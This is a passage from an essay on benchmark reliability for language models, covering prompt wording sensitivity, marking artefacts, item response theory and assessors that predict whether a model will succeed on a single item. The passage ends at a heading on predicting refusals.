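On GSM8K, a school arithmetic benchmark where each answer is either right or wrong, GPT-4.1's mismatch rate was 3.1%. On 15% of questions, at least one wording got a different verdict from the others. Some of this probably comes from faulty paraphrases, since human markers agreed that the meaning was unchanged for only 92.4% of the GSM8K pairs they checked. Each question had about eight paraphrases, so if errors are independent, nearly half of the questions could have at least one faulty paraphrase. A stricter filter, which required GPT-5 to agree as well, cut GPT-4.1's mismatch rate to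 2.0%.

Faghih and colleagues also ran each wording only once, at the most deterministic setting. That setting does not remove all randomness, so a few of the remaining mismatches may be ordinary variation between runs. The effect for GPT-4.1 on arithmetic is therefore real but small. The newest models they tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) included two somewhat newer models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. They tested typos, missing words, stray quotation marks, paraphrases and many other changes. For each kind of change, they took the version that lowered the score most on each of six benchmarks and averaged the losses. Claude lost 6.5 points from changes to individual words but only 0.4 from paraphrasing. GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points from word changes and 5.7 from paraphrasing.

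Romanou and colleagues then split the variance of the marks into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up more than a quarter of the total variance for the two commercial models and about half for most of the open ones. But each version was run only once, so this share also includes ordinary variation between runs. The researchers therefore treat it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

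### How much of this is a marking error?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much reported prompt sensitivity comes from the marking, not the models. Many older studies used log-likelihood scoring, which counts whichever listed option the model gives the highest probability as its choice. Others searched the response for an answer in one fixed format. A new prompt can change how a model expresses its answer without changing the answer itself, and rigid marking then records a failure. The difference between strict and loose marking on IFBench is a mild example of this.

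Hua and colleagues tested seven models with 12 prompt templates that changed the instructions and answer format but not the question. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% under log-likelihood scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When another model read the answers and judged their meaning, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The objection that the scoring method causes much of the spread also applies to the 80% and 27% that Sclar and colleagues reported for Llama 2, because those scores also came from ranking the options.

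In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) traced a drop in accuracy to a fault in their own software. When they asked five small open models to reason step by step, the average score on ARC-Challenge fell to 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Their program had looked for the answer letter only at the start of the response or the start of its last line. A better search of the same responses raised the average to 76%, close to the 80% that the models averaged with other prompts.

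So large swings in an average are suspect until somebody has read the responses. But the objection is much weaker against changes on individual items, and the best evidence comes from Hua and colleagues themselves. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. They gave the same verdict under every template for only 73% of the questions overall, and for 52% on GPQA-Diamond.

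Hua and colleagues present the 73% as a sign of stability. It is reassuring for benchmark scores but much less so for a single question, because on the other 27% at least one template changed whether the answer was right. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's average hardly moved between templates, yet the verdicts differed between templates on 14% of the questions that people marked. Rigid matching cannot have caused these differences, because people marked the answers, but some may be run-to-run variation, because each template got only one run per question.

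The objection also mostly does not apply to the irrelevant-context study, which used a model instructed to find the final answer in each response and subtracted sampling noise.

Karmakar and Chatterjee found one large effect on average scores that did not come from the step-by-step prompt. Moving the instruction away from a one-sentence input lowered accuracy by 6 to 47 points in all ten combinations of five small models and two short classification tasks. They suggest that the change made it unclear whether the task was to classify the sentence or continue it, though they did not test this. The same change made little difference on longer reasoning questions.

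*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports tests of eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, under three kinds of prompt. No model's score differed significantly between prompts, and the leading models stayed between 97% and 99%. The significance test, Cochran's Q, compares total scores, in which opposite changes cancel. The high scores are better evidence of stability, because a model that gets at least 97% right under two prompts can switch between right and wrong on at most 6% of questions. Changing the prompt therefore has a limited effect on material that a model has nearly mastered, though the average score doesn't show which questions could still be affected.

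### Why averaging over prompts does not steady an answer

A common remedy is to run a benchmark with many prompts and report the average. This helps when comparing models, because the average depends less on one arbitrary choice. Romanou and colleagues found that a single kind of change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases, and Schilling-Wilhelmi, Alampara and Jablonka (2025), in *Lifting the Benchmark Iceberg with Item-Response Theory*, found that minor implementation details can also change rankings.

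To see what it does for a single item, write the success probability on item i with template w as

p_iw = a_i + t_w + u_iw.

Here a_i is item i's average over all templates, t_w is how much template w raises or lowers the whole benchmark, and u_iw is that template's particular effect on item i.

With one template, the score is off by t_w plus the mean of u_iw over the items. That mean is usually tiny because the effects on different items cancel. If u_iw is typically 10 points in either direction and independent across 500 items, its mean is typically less than half a point. Averaging over m templates divides the variance due to t_w by m. This makes the score steadier but doesn't change any p_iw, so the full u_iw still affects a user who sends one question in one wording.

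Most of the evidence above fits a small t_w and a large u_iw on some items. On the question where the two openings in the politeness test differed by 61 points, their average would be about 30 points off for either opening. Testing more openings would improve the estimate of a_i for that question, which is useful if users' wordings resemble the tested ones, but it would not give the success probability for an untested wording.

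Unlike averaging the scores, combining the answers changes what the user receives. Salinas and Morstatter (2024), in *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, combined a model's predictions from several prompt variations and got higher overall accuracy than from nearly all the single prompts they tried. A majority vote makes individual answers more consistent, including wrong ones. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the model has an independent 60% chance of answering correctly under each of 11 wordings. The majority is then right about 75% of the time. If the chance is only 40% under each wording, the majority is right about 25% of the time.

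Faghih and colleagues tried a version that uses less compute, in which the model writes its own paraphrases before giving one answer. Six of seven models got more SimpleQA questions right, but they also gave more wrong answers because they declined fewer questions. For Qwen 3 8B, correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and incorrect ones from 48.3% to 76.3%.

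## What does item response theory say about one model on one item?

The success probabilities in the previous sections came from running a model on the same item many times. Psychologists can rarely test people this way, because people remember the question. Instead, they use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate a person's chance of answering an item correctly from that person's results on other items and other people's results on the same item. AI researchers now apply IRT to benchmarks, with language models as the test-takers.

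### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

*Item Response Theory* (Sijtsma and Junker, 2006) describes IRT as an attempt to improve on classical test theory, which treats a person's score as a true score plus random error. The true score is the average the person would get over many independent repetitions of the test, so it does not describe any one item. In 1952 Frederic Lord gave each item its own curve showing how the chance of a correct answer rises with ability.

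The simplest curve in common use is the one-parameter logistic model of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch. For a test-taker of ability θ and an item of difficulty b,

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

Ability is a number measuring how well the test-taker does on items of this kind. Difficulty is the ability at which the chance of success is one half. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch writes the same relationship as a product, in which the odds of success equal the person's ability times the item's easiness.

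Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, set out the two-parameter logistic model, which adds a discrimination a, greater than zero, for each item:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Discrimination measures how steeply the chance of success rises as ability passes the item's difficulty. Birnbaum had evidence that items differ in discrimination. In data from 3,805 people on five language tests, the correlation between single items and the total score varied at least five times as much as chance would explain.

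On an item of difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, a test-taker of ability 2 has a chance of success of 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 0.88. The table adds two harder items and a higher discrimination.

| Difficulty | Chance with discrimination 1 | Chance with discrimination 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

Both columns average 0.50, so a test made up of these three items would have an expected score of 50%. Under IRT, the model's chances of answering the individual items correctly are very different.

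The scale has no natural zero. Adding 3 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so an ability of 2 is meaningful only within the set of test-takers and items analysed together.

The evaluator estimates these numbers from a table of marks with one row per language model and one column per item. A program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed marks most probable. For a new model, the evaluator keeps the items' difficulties and discriminations fixed, runs the model on some of the items and estimates its ability. The formula then gives the model's chance of answering each of the other items correctly.

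The only property of the new model that affects that chance is its ability. In the one-parameter model, as Rasch proved, the number of correct answers contains all the information about ability, so it makes no difference which answers were correct. In the two-parameter model, the same is true of a total that weights each correct answer by the item's discrimination. Two language models with the same total on the same items therefore get the same predicted chance on every item.

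If models A and B from the first section each decline 99 of the 100 requests in a single run, the one-parameter model assigns them the same ability and the same chance of declining request 37, even though B never declines it. Any difference between its predictions for requests 37 and 38 comes from how other models handled those requests.

### The assumptions

Sijtsma and Junker list three assumptions behind most IRT models. Unidimensionality means a single ability is enough to account for the results. Monotonicity means the chance of success on an item never falls as ability rises. Local independence means that once the ability is known, the result on one item gives no further information about another.

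Under local independence, two items can still correlate strongly across a whole group of test-takers, because the able ones tend to get both right and the weak ones tend to get both wrong. Among test-takers of equal ability, the correlation should vanish.

The assumption fails for people who learn during the test, or who have special knowledge that helps with some of the items. A language model that receives every question in a fresh session cannot learn from the earlier ones, but it may still have special knowledge. If some models saw a batch of the questions during training, success on one question in the batch predicts success on the others, even among models of equal ability.

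IRT also needs enough test-takers to estimate each item's difficulty. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, point out that AI evaluators often have only tens or hundreds of distinct models, and that running the same model repeatedly does not add test-takers.

In the best case for the one-parameter model, 55 language models all have an ability equal to an item's difficulty, and the evaluator knows those abilities exactly. Even then, the 95% margin of error on the difficulty is about ±0.53, so a predicted 50% chance of a correct answer could really be anywhere from 37% to 63%. With 3,805 test-takers, the range would be 48% to 52%.

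### Does 0.88 describe one test-taker or many?

A predicted chance of 0.88 could mean two things, both discussed by Holland (1990) in *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models*. Under the "stochastic subject" reading, the chance belongs to the individual, so this test-taker succeeds in 88% of attempts. Under the random sampling reading, the chance comes from drawing one test-taker at random from everyone with the same ability, 88% of whom succeed.

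Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, illustrate the difference with an imaginary person, John, who has well below average intelligence and a predicted 0.70 chance of completing "2 + 2 = …" correctly. Under the stochastic subject reading, John would get it right 70% of the time. Under the sampling reading, 70% of people at John's level always get it right and the other 30% never do, and we can't tell from John's ability which group he is in.

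If everybody at John's ability level has a 0.70 chance of success on an item, about 70% of them will succeed on any one occasion. But a 70% success rate in the group does not imply that John's own chance is 0.70 unless we assume that everybody of equal ability has the same chance on the item. No other assumption of IRT implies this, and Borsboom and colleagues call the connection between group and individual "little more than an article of faith".

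Nobody can check it properly with people, because John would have to forget the question after each attempt. Rasch had noticed the same obstacle with his intelligence tests. People usually did somewhat better when they repeated them, and after a few repetitions they would have recognised several of the questions.

A language model can receive the same question in many separate sessions, with no memory of the earlier ones. Takayama and Shimizu note that this makes nearly independent repetitions much easier to arrange, though it does not guarantee independence. An evaluator could run 100 language models with an ability of about 2 on an item of difficulty 0, 50 times each. If the predicted 88% chance of success applies to each model, each should succeed about 44 times. If it describes only the group, about 88 models should succeed every time and 12 should fail every time.

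A single run per model would give about 88 successes under either reading. This is the same problem as with models A and B, except that the variation is now across language models instead of requests. A second run would again help distinguish the two readings, since both runs would succeed 77% of the time under the first and 88% under the second.

Many real cases probably lie between these extremes. On GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, most success probabilities from the repeated runs in the first section were near 0 or 1. For most of those model and item pairs, a prediction of 0.88 cannot be the share of one model's runs that succeed, so the sampling reading is the safer default. An evaluator who knows only a model's ability should expect success with probability 0.88, but that particular model may fail the item every time.

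### Groups and individuals in psychology

Group results in psychology can describe individuals poorly. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018) compared variation between people with variation within the same people over repeated measurements in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*. They found that the averages agreed to some degree, but the variance around them was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups.

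Relationships between variables can also differ between a group and the individuals in it. *Person, Population, Mechanism*, a review of psychological methods, gives an example from the same study. People who felt more fear than others also avoided more situations. But when the researchers followed people over time, some showed no link between their own fear and avoidance, and a few avoided less when they were more afraid.

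*Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* explains that group results carry over to individuals only under a condition called ergodicity. Roughly, every individual must follow the same statistical pattern, and the pattern must not change over time. People usually meet neither requirement. A language model with fixed settings on a stable server does not change over time, so only differences between individuals can stop group results from carrying over.

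The factor of two to four does not apply to language models, because it describes human feelings and behaviour measured repeatedly over time, not success on test items. In addition, at temperature zero the variation within a model can be far smaller than the variation between models.

Language models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at law, and IRT represents such correlations as a shared ability. But because the correlations come from comparing different models, they do not show that improving one model's mathematics will also improve its performance in law.

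### Predicting averages from a few items

IRT is very good at saving money when an evaluator wants to estimate a model's ability and can choose which items to run. In the two-parameter model, the information from one item is a²p(1 − p), where a is the item's discrimination and p is the evaluated model's predicted chance of success. With a discrimination of 1, an item provides 0.25 units of information when the predicted chance is 50%, but only about 0.10 when it is 88%. Adaptive tests therefore choose each new item to suit the ability estimated so far.

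In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on WILD, a dataset of 65 language models' answers to 109,564 items from 163 tasks. They described each model by one general ability and several more specific ones. In each of 20 random splits, they estimated the item parameters from 55 models and tested the predictions on the other ten.

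Sixteen well-chosen items were enough to predict a model's average scores on 112 tasks it had not yet attempted, with a mean error below 7 percentage points. With 128 items, the error fell below 6 points. Taking account of the number of tokens each item required cut the text that a model had to read and write from 141,000 tokens to 22,000 for the same 7-point accuracy. The main results exclude reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but a preliminary analysis suggests that the method also works for them.

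The 7-point error is in task averages, which Krumdick and colleagues chose because they are easier to interpret and closer to how people use benchmarks. The error on single items can be much larger, because errors in opposite directions cancel in the average.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied adaptive testing to models still in training. They estimated item parameters from 102 language models, then chose items to match each new model's ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their method used one-fiftieth as many items as random sampling, but gave steadier results and better predicted how models would rank on a related benchmark.

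### Finding faulty items

Sometimes an item's answer key is wrong. Strong models that answer correctly are then marked wrong, so success on that item falls as ability rises. This violates monotonicity, and evaluators can use the violation to find the faulty item.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did so with 114 models and seven benchmarks. They used a four-parameter model,

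P(success) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The floor c is the chance that a very weak model is marked correct on the item, which may happen by guessing. The ceiling d is the same chance for an arbitrarily strong model. Land and Bikel fitted the curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling at 1 and once with it at 0. If a ceiling of 0 fit the marks better, stronger models were giving the official answer less often, and the item was suspect.

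The method flagged 874 benchmark items. One asks about business etiquette in Japan, and its official best answer is that women are expected to lead meetings. Of the flagged items, 81% had a wrong label or no single defensible answer, compared with 3% of the items it did not flag. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no clear answer, 95% had wrong labels.

These percentages depend on verdicts from GPT-5.4, which combined the judgements of several strong models. If strong models share a mistaken belief, the method can flag a correct answer key, and the check can wrongly confirm that the key is wrong. A person should still read a flagged item before anybody changes its key.

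A faulty answer key also affects comparisons between versions of a model. If a new version switches from the key's wrong answer to the right one, its success rate on that item falls, and an evaluator who trusts the key will record a regression.

IRT can estimate little about an item when every model gets the same result on it. Before fitting their curves, Land and Bikel removed 1,685 items on which all the generative models agreed, a large share of them from the safety parts of the benchmarks. The same would happen with a hazardous request that every tested model declines. The results would show that declining it is easy for these models, but they could not distinguish a failure rate of one in a thousand from one in a million.

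### Models stronger than those in the data

Item difficulties estimated from one group of models may not apply to a new model. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compared 11 ways of estimating a full benchmark score from at most 50 items, including two based on IRT. It used 19 benchmarks, with complete results from at least 84 models on each.

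They first chose the new models at random, so these resembled the models already in the data. The better of the two IRT methods then cut the average error by about 30% compared with a plain average over 50 random items. A simpler method, which used regression to predict the full score from results on random items, cut it by 37%.

Then Zhang, Dorner and Hardt used the weaker models' results as data and treated the best models as new. This is closer to real use, since developers most want to test a model that may be better than all its predecessors. Most of the methods did no better than the plain average, and only one was reliably better. That method starts with the plain average and corrects it for any difference in predicted difficulty between the sampled items and the rest. Its advantage was modest, and it shrank as the gap between the new models and the weaker ones grew.

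In the WILD study, Krumdick and colleagues use "extrapolation" for predictions about new tasks, but they divided the language models at random. Their 7-point error therefore applies to new models that resemble the old ones, and it could be larger for a model well ahead of all 55.

An item's difficulty is even harder to estimate when nearly all the older models fail on it, because the item could be just beyond their ability or far beyond it. A stronger model might then get it right every time or never.

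### Equal ability, different successes

A single ability estimate can hide large differences, even between models that resemble each other. In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1,348 language models on 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. A small Phi model got 3,253 items right and a larger DeepSeek model got 3,239. On 2,158 items, only one of the two was right: Phi on 1,086 and DeepSeek on 1,072.

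If both models had a 56% chance of getting each item right, they would disagree on about 2,800 items by luck, so that count alone does not refute the idea of a shared ability. The pattern of the disagreements is better evidence against it. Phi scored 92% on 250 questions about the order of adjectives, and DeepSeek scored 56%. On 250 questions about geometric shapes, Phi scored 22% and DeepSeek 56%. These gaps are many times what chance would produce between two models of equal ability.

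The most extreme example comes from "Web of Lies", a set of 250 logic puzzles with yes-or-no answers. A model called BgGPT got all 122 of the "Yes" puzzles right and all 128 of the "No" puzzles wrong. Another, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. Their scores were 49% and 51%, and an IRT model with one ability would give both almost the same chance of success on any given puzzle. The records do not include the models' answers, but the results would look like this if BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No".

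Luo and colleagues describe such differences with a latent space item response model (LSIRM). It places every language model and every item on a two-dimensional map and lowers the chance of success as the distance between them grows:

log-odds of success = ability + easiness − distance.

The log-odds are the logarithm of P / (1 − P). If a language model has ability 2 and is at the same point as an item with easiness 0, it has a 0.88 chance of answering correctly. A second model with the same ability, two units away from the item, has a 0.50 chance.

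The computer places the points using only the marks, without the questions or the answer key, but items with the same correct answer often ended up close together, especially in tasks with "Yes" and "No" answers. Some of this grouping comes from the way answers are marked. In a separate test of 18 models, it was stronger when the evaluators compared the probabilities of option labels such as A and B than when they compared the full text of the options.

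Luo and colleagues also estimated how much each model gained or lost from its success with particular correct answers. Leaving this effect out of the score moved Phi from 396th place to 814th and DeepSeek from 344th to 97th. The new ranking may not be more accurate, because in the separate test, leaving out a similar effect made the ranking agree less well with one based on the full text of the answers.

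The map slightly improves predictions of single responses. Luo and colleagues hid some of the marks of 100 models and predicted them from the rest. Their starting formula already had a separate term for each model on each combination of task and correct answer. Adding the map cut the mean squared error from 0.112 to 0.105, while always predicting 50% would give an error of 0.25. The models and items with hidden marks also appeared elsewhere in the data, so the result does not show how well the map would work for a new model.

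### Why one ability moves every item the same way

A single ability has a further consequence when a developer replaces one version of a model with another. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of success are a(θ − b). If the ability changes from θ_old to θ_new and the item stays the same, then

change in log-odds = a(θ_new − θ_old).

The difficulty has cancelled out and a is positive for every item, so the change has the same sign on every item. If ability rises from 2 to 2.5, the three chances in the earlier example rise from 0.88 to 0.92, from 0.50 to 0.62 and from 0.12 to 0.18. If the average over a fixed set of items stays the same, the ability must have stayed the same, so the formula predicts no change on any item.

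Over 50 runs per item, the three OpenAI models showed a real fall in success probability on one item alongside a real rise on another, which is impossible under this formula.

Luo and colleagues give the example of two variants of a small model, Mistral 7B, that differed by only 17 correct answers over the whole benchmark and by four on a set of 250 questions about humorous changes to names. Within that set, one variant did about 30 points better on questions whose correct option was A, and the other did about 35 points better on those where it was C. A difference in a single ability would have favoured the same variant on both groups.

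If an item has negative discrimination, every model becomes less likely to answer it correctly as its ability rises, which is the pattern a wrong answer key produces. Negative discrimination therefore cannot explain an item on which one upgrade helps and another of the same size harms.

With several abilities, item response theory does allow a new version to improve on some items and get worse on others. Suppose a new version gains half a unit in calculation and loses half a unit in following formatting instructions. Its chance of answering correctly rises on items that need only calculation, falls on items that need only formatting, and stays the same on items that need both equally. The statistical model in the WILD study allows this, and so does LSIRM, where a new version can occupy a new place on the map.

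The evaluator must then run the new version on enough items to estimate each of its abilities or its place on the map. Success rates on items that draw on the same abilities in the same proportions still have to rise or fall together. If the new version has picked up one false fact that affects a single question, only runs on that question can reveal the change.

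## Can success on a new item be predicted before the model is run?

Item response theory can predict a model's result on an item only if other models have already answered that item. Usually, no model has answered a customer's next request before. An assessor is a separate predictor built for this situation. It uses the text of an item to estimate the probability that a particular model will succeed, without running the model.

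Researchers build an assessor from items the model has already answered and the marks it received. They train a program on these results to find which features of an item are associated with success or failure. A user who sees a low predicted chance of success on a new item can give it to another system or a person instead.

*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses two driving systems to illustrate why predicting failures is useful. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other detects more pedestrians overall but misses some at random. The first is safer despite its lower average, because a human driver can take over at night.

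### Measuring a prediction

Suppose an assessor makes predictions for 100 items, and the model then gets 70 of them right.

| Predicted chance of success | Items | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40 | 38 | 2 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 12 |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 16 |

Discrimination is the ability to rank successes above failures. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen item the model got right had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen item it got wrong, with a tie counting as half. A perfect assessor scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. In the example, the AUROC is 0.83.

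Calibration is the agreement between predictions and success rates. To calculate the expected calibration error, sort the predictions into bins and average the gaps between each bin's mean prediction and its share of successes, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. Here the error is zero, because the model succeeded on exactly 95%, 70% and 20% of the items in the three groups, as predicted.

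An assessor needs both calibration and discrimination. If a model succeeded on 70 of 100 items, an assessor that predicted 70% for every item would have a calibration error of zero, but its AUROC would be 0.5. Anyone who uses an aggregate score to predict single items is using such an assessor, because every item gets the same prediction.

The accuracy-rejection curve shows what a user gains by refusing to run the model on the items with the lowest predictions.

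| Items rejected | Items accepted | Accuracy on accepted items |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70% |
| Those with a 20% prediction | 80 | 82.5% |
| Those with a 20% or 70% prediction | 40 | 95% |

A user who requires 80% accuracy can use the model on 80 of the items, one who requires 90% can use it on 40, and one who requires 99% cannot use it on any. Two of the 40 items accepted at the 90% requirement still fail, and their predictions are the same as those of the 38 that succeed.

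Pacchiardi and colleagues rank model-assessor pairs by the share of accepted items. Ranking by predictability alone would favour a model that always fails, since its results are perfectly predictable.

### Predictions within one benchmark

PredictaBoard contains the results of 41 language models (38 open models and three versions of GPT-4o) on the 11,383 questions of MMLU-Pro. Pacchiardi and colleagues converted the text of each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in four ways. They then trained three kinds of classifier on each embedding, which produced 12 assessors for each model and 492 model-assessor pairs in all.

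On questions held back from training, most pairs scored close to chance, and the best had an AUROC near 0.7. At a required accuracy of 80%, a user could accept a fairly large share of items, but the best model was already close to that target, scoring 75% without any rejections. The share fell sharply at 90% and was near zero for every pair above 95%. All these shares are somewhat too high, because the calculation sets the cut-off using the test results, while a real user has to choose it beforehand.

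The assessors did worse on a different benchmark. When Pacchiardi and colleagues applied the assessors trained on MMLU-Pro to BIG-Bench Hard, the accepted shares were lower and different pairs ranked highest.

These results come from simple assessors and models that are now old. Embeddings capture a question's topic better than its difficulty. Models also answer some multiple-choice questions correctly through lucky guesses, which no assessor can predict.

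### Rating what an item demands

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the embeddings with ratings that a person can read. The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks.

1. **Rate the items.** Each of 18 scales has a written rubric describing levels from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual the item is and how long a competent person would need for it. A nineteenth number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with the consensus of human raters.
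2. **Measure the model's abilities.** The evaluator runs the model on the rated items. For each scale, the evaluator keeps the items on which no other demand is higher, plots the success rate at each level and fits a falling curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural science.
3. **Compare abilities with demands.** A 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning. A typical question from GSM8K, the school arithmetic benchmark, demands only 2, 1 and 0, and the model scores 90.5% there. Questions from the hard part of OlymMATH, an olympiad collection, demand around 4 and sometimes 5, and it scores 13.3%.
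4. **Turn the comparison into a probability.** The supplement to the paper gives a formula for this. For each scale, Zhou and colleagues use the one-parameter logistic formula from item response theory, with the demand in place of the difficulty. With an ability of 4.3, a demand of 2 gives 0.91 and a demand of 5 gives 0.33. They then combine the 18 values and the chance of a lucky guess in a type of average that leans towards the lowest values, because one missing ability can be enough to cause a failure.

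At its best setting, the formula has an average AUROC of 0.76 across the models, but its predictions are off by about 11 percentage points. The main results come from a different assessor, a random forest, which is a program that averages many decision trees. It learns directly from the 19 ratings of each item and one model's marks, without using the ability profile.

IRT difficulties depend on which other models are in the data, but the item ratings and model abilities do not. An evaluator can therefore rate a new item and immediately predict whether a model will succeed on it.

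### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In the preprint of the same paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give the full comparison with two other assessors, a random forest that uses embeddings and a small Llama model that they trained on the text of the questions. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC and then the calibration error in percentage points. Both are averages over the 15 models, weighted towards the more accurate ones.

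| Assessor | New items from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84; 1.1 | 0.81; 2.2 | 0.75; 3.7 |
| Trained Llama | 0.84; 4.3 | 0.79; 7.5 | 0.69; 12.1 |
| Embeddings | 0.81; 3.2 | 0.74; 4.7 | 0.48; 11.4 |

On familiar tasks, the Llama assessor ranks items as well as the demand ratings do, but its calibration is worse. On new benchmarks, it does much worse than the demand ratings, and the embeddings do slightly worse than chance. Once the items had demand ratings, training on them took about four seconds per model, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama assessor.

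The demand-based assessor transfers to new benchmarks better for some models than for others. Its AUROC falls only from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for o1, the most accurate model in the study. Zhou and colleagues attribute the weaker results for strong models partly to a shortage of very hard items. They tested the December 2024 version of o1. Today's models would fail on even fewer of these items, so an assessor would have fewer failures to learn from.

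The items were also cleaner than ordinary requests. Zhou and colleagues removed those that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous, subjective or having a wrong answer key, and about 12% of the rest because two automated graders did not clearly agree on GPT-4o's answer. They point out that remaining errors in the marks and ratings probably lower the measured AUROC a little. But customers may send ambiguous requests that nobody has filtered out.

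### How much comes from recognising the benchmark?

The demand-based assessor gave GPT-4o at least a 90% chance of success on 5,615 of the 16,108 items, or 35%. The assessor was well calibrated, so a user who required 90% accuracy could have accepted GPT-4o's answers on at least that many items. The two studies set different tasks, so this result is not directly comparable with PredictaBoard's, which looks far worse.

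PredictaBoard's main test uses a single benchmark, while Zhou and colleagues mix 20. GPT-4o's accuracy on these ranges from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic. Suppose all 20 were the same size, and an assessor used only the benchmark each item came from, predicting GPT-4o's average accuracy there. Based on the published averages, its AUROC would be about 0.81, close to the 0.88 achieved using the demand ratings, even though it could not distinguish between any two items from the same benchmark.

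The embeddings show the same effect. They reach an AUROC of 0.81 on the mixed collection, but similar assessors in PredictaBoard rarely approach 0.7. Much of a high AUROC on mixed tasks can therefore come from average success rates over smaller groups of items.

This does not explain away the results on new benchmarks, where the assessor has no average to use. An AUROC of 0.83 for GPT-4o on benchmarks absent from the training data shows that the ratings carry information about difficulty. Some of that information may be about which benchmarks are hard rather than which items within them are hard.

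Some of the predictability also comes from how people construct tests. Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor on three numbers for each item: how unusual it is, how long it takes and how easy its answer is to guess. The assessor reached 0.74 on familiar tasks and 0.64 on new benchmarks, without any rating of the knowledge or reasoning required.

### Difficulty for people and for models

Zhou and colleagues based the levels of their scales on the proportion of people who can solve an item. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten can solve an item at level 2, one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They have not checked these proportions against real test results, but the ratings still predict models' successes fairly well.

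The NIST report on 22 models, however, found that question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the difficulty estimated from the models' results. The labels were for items in GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level science benchmark.

The range of items probably explains much of this contrast. GPQA-Diamond consists entirely of very hard questions, and a difference between two questions that matters to a physicist may not affect a language model's success. The other study's items run from simple date arithmetic to olympiad mathematics, and over that range what is hard for people is largely also hard for models. A single difficulty label also doesn't distinguish questions that need rare knowledge from those that need long reasoning, and which kind is harder varies between models.

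The random forests provide some evidence of such differences. The rating for logical reasoning was the second most important of the 19 numbers for predicting the Llama models' success, but it was not among the top ten for the DeepSeek models. An item's difficulty for one family of models is therefore an imperfect guide to its difficulty for another.

People are also bad at predicting whether a model will be right. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a forecasting challenge in which participants barely beat chance when predicting GPT-4's success. They also cite evidence that a model's success on hard items does not guarantee success on easy ones in the same subject. A user who trusts a model with easy questions because it answered a few hard ones is relying on a pattern that holds much better for people than for models.

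### Asking a language model for the prediction

Another approach is to ask a language model how well a system will do. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) describes a predictor for a competition in which entrants may see at most 31 graded answers from the system in question. Claude Opus 5.5 first estimates what share of the benchmark the system will get right, and this estimate then counts as much as four graded answers:

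prediction = (4 × estimate + number right) / (4 + number of graded answers).

If the estimate is 70% and the system gets two of the first seven questions right, the prediction drops to 44%. That figure is still one average for the whole benchmark. To distinguish between questions, the predictor also uses an estimate of how hard each one is for a typical system and, where available, other systems' answers to it.

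A model has no clear advantage in predicting its own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models that read an evaluation's exact questions predicted their own rates on it with a correlation of only 0.24. When they used a record of their past results instead, the correlation was 0.19. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst with the same records, reached 0.28. These correlations are for rates over whole evaluations, so they do not show how well these methods work on a single item.

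### Predicting refusals one request at a time

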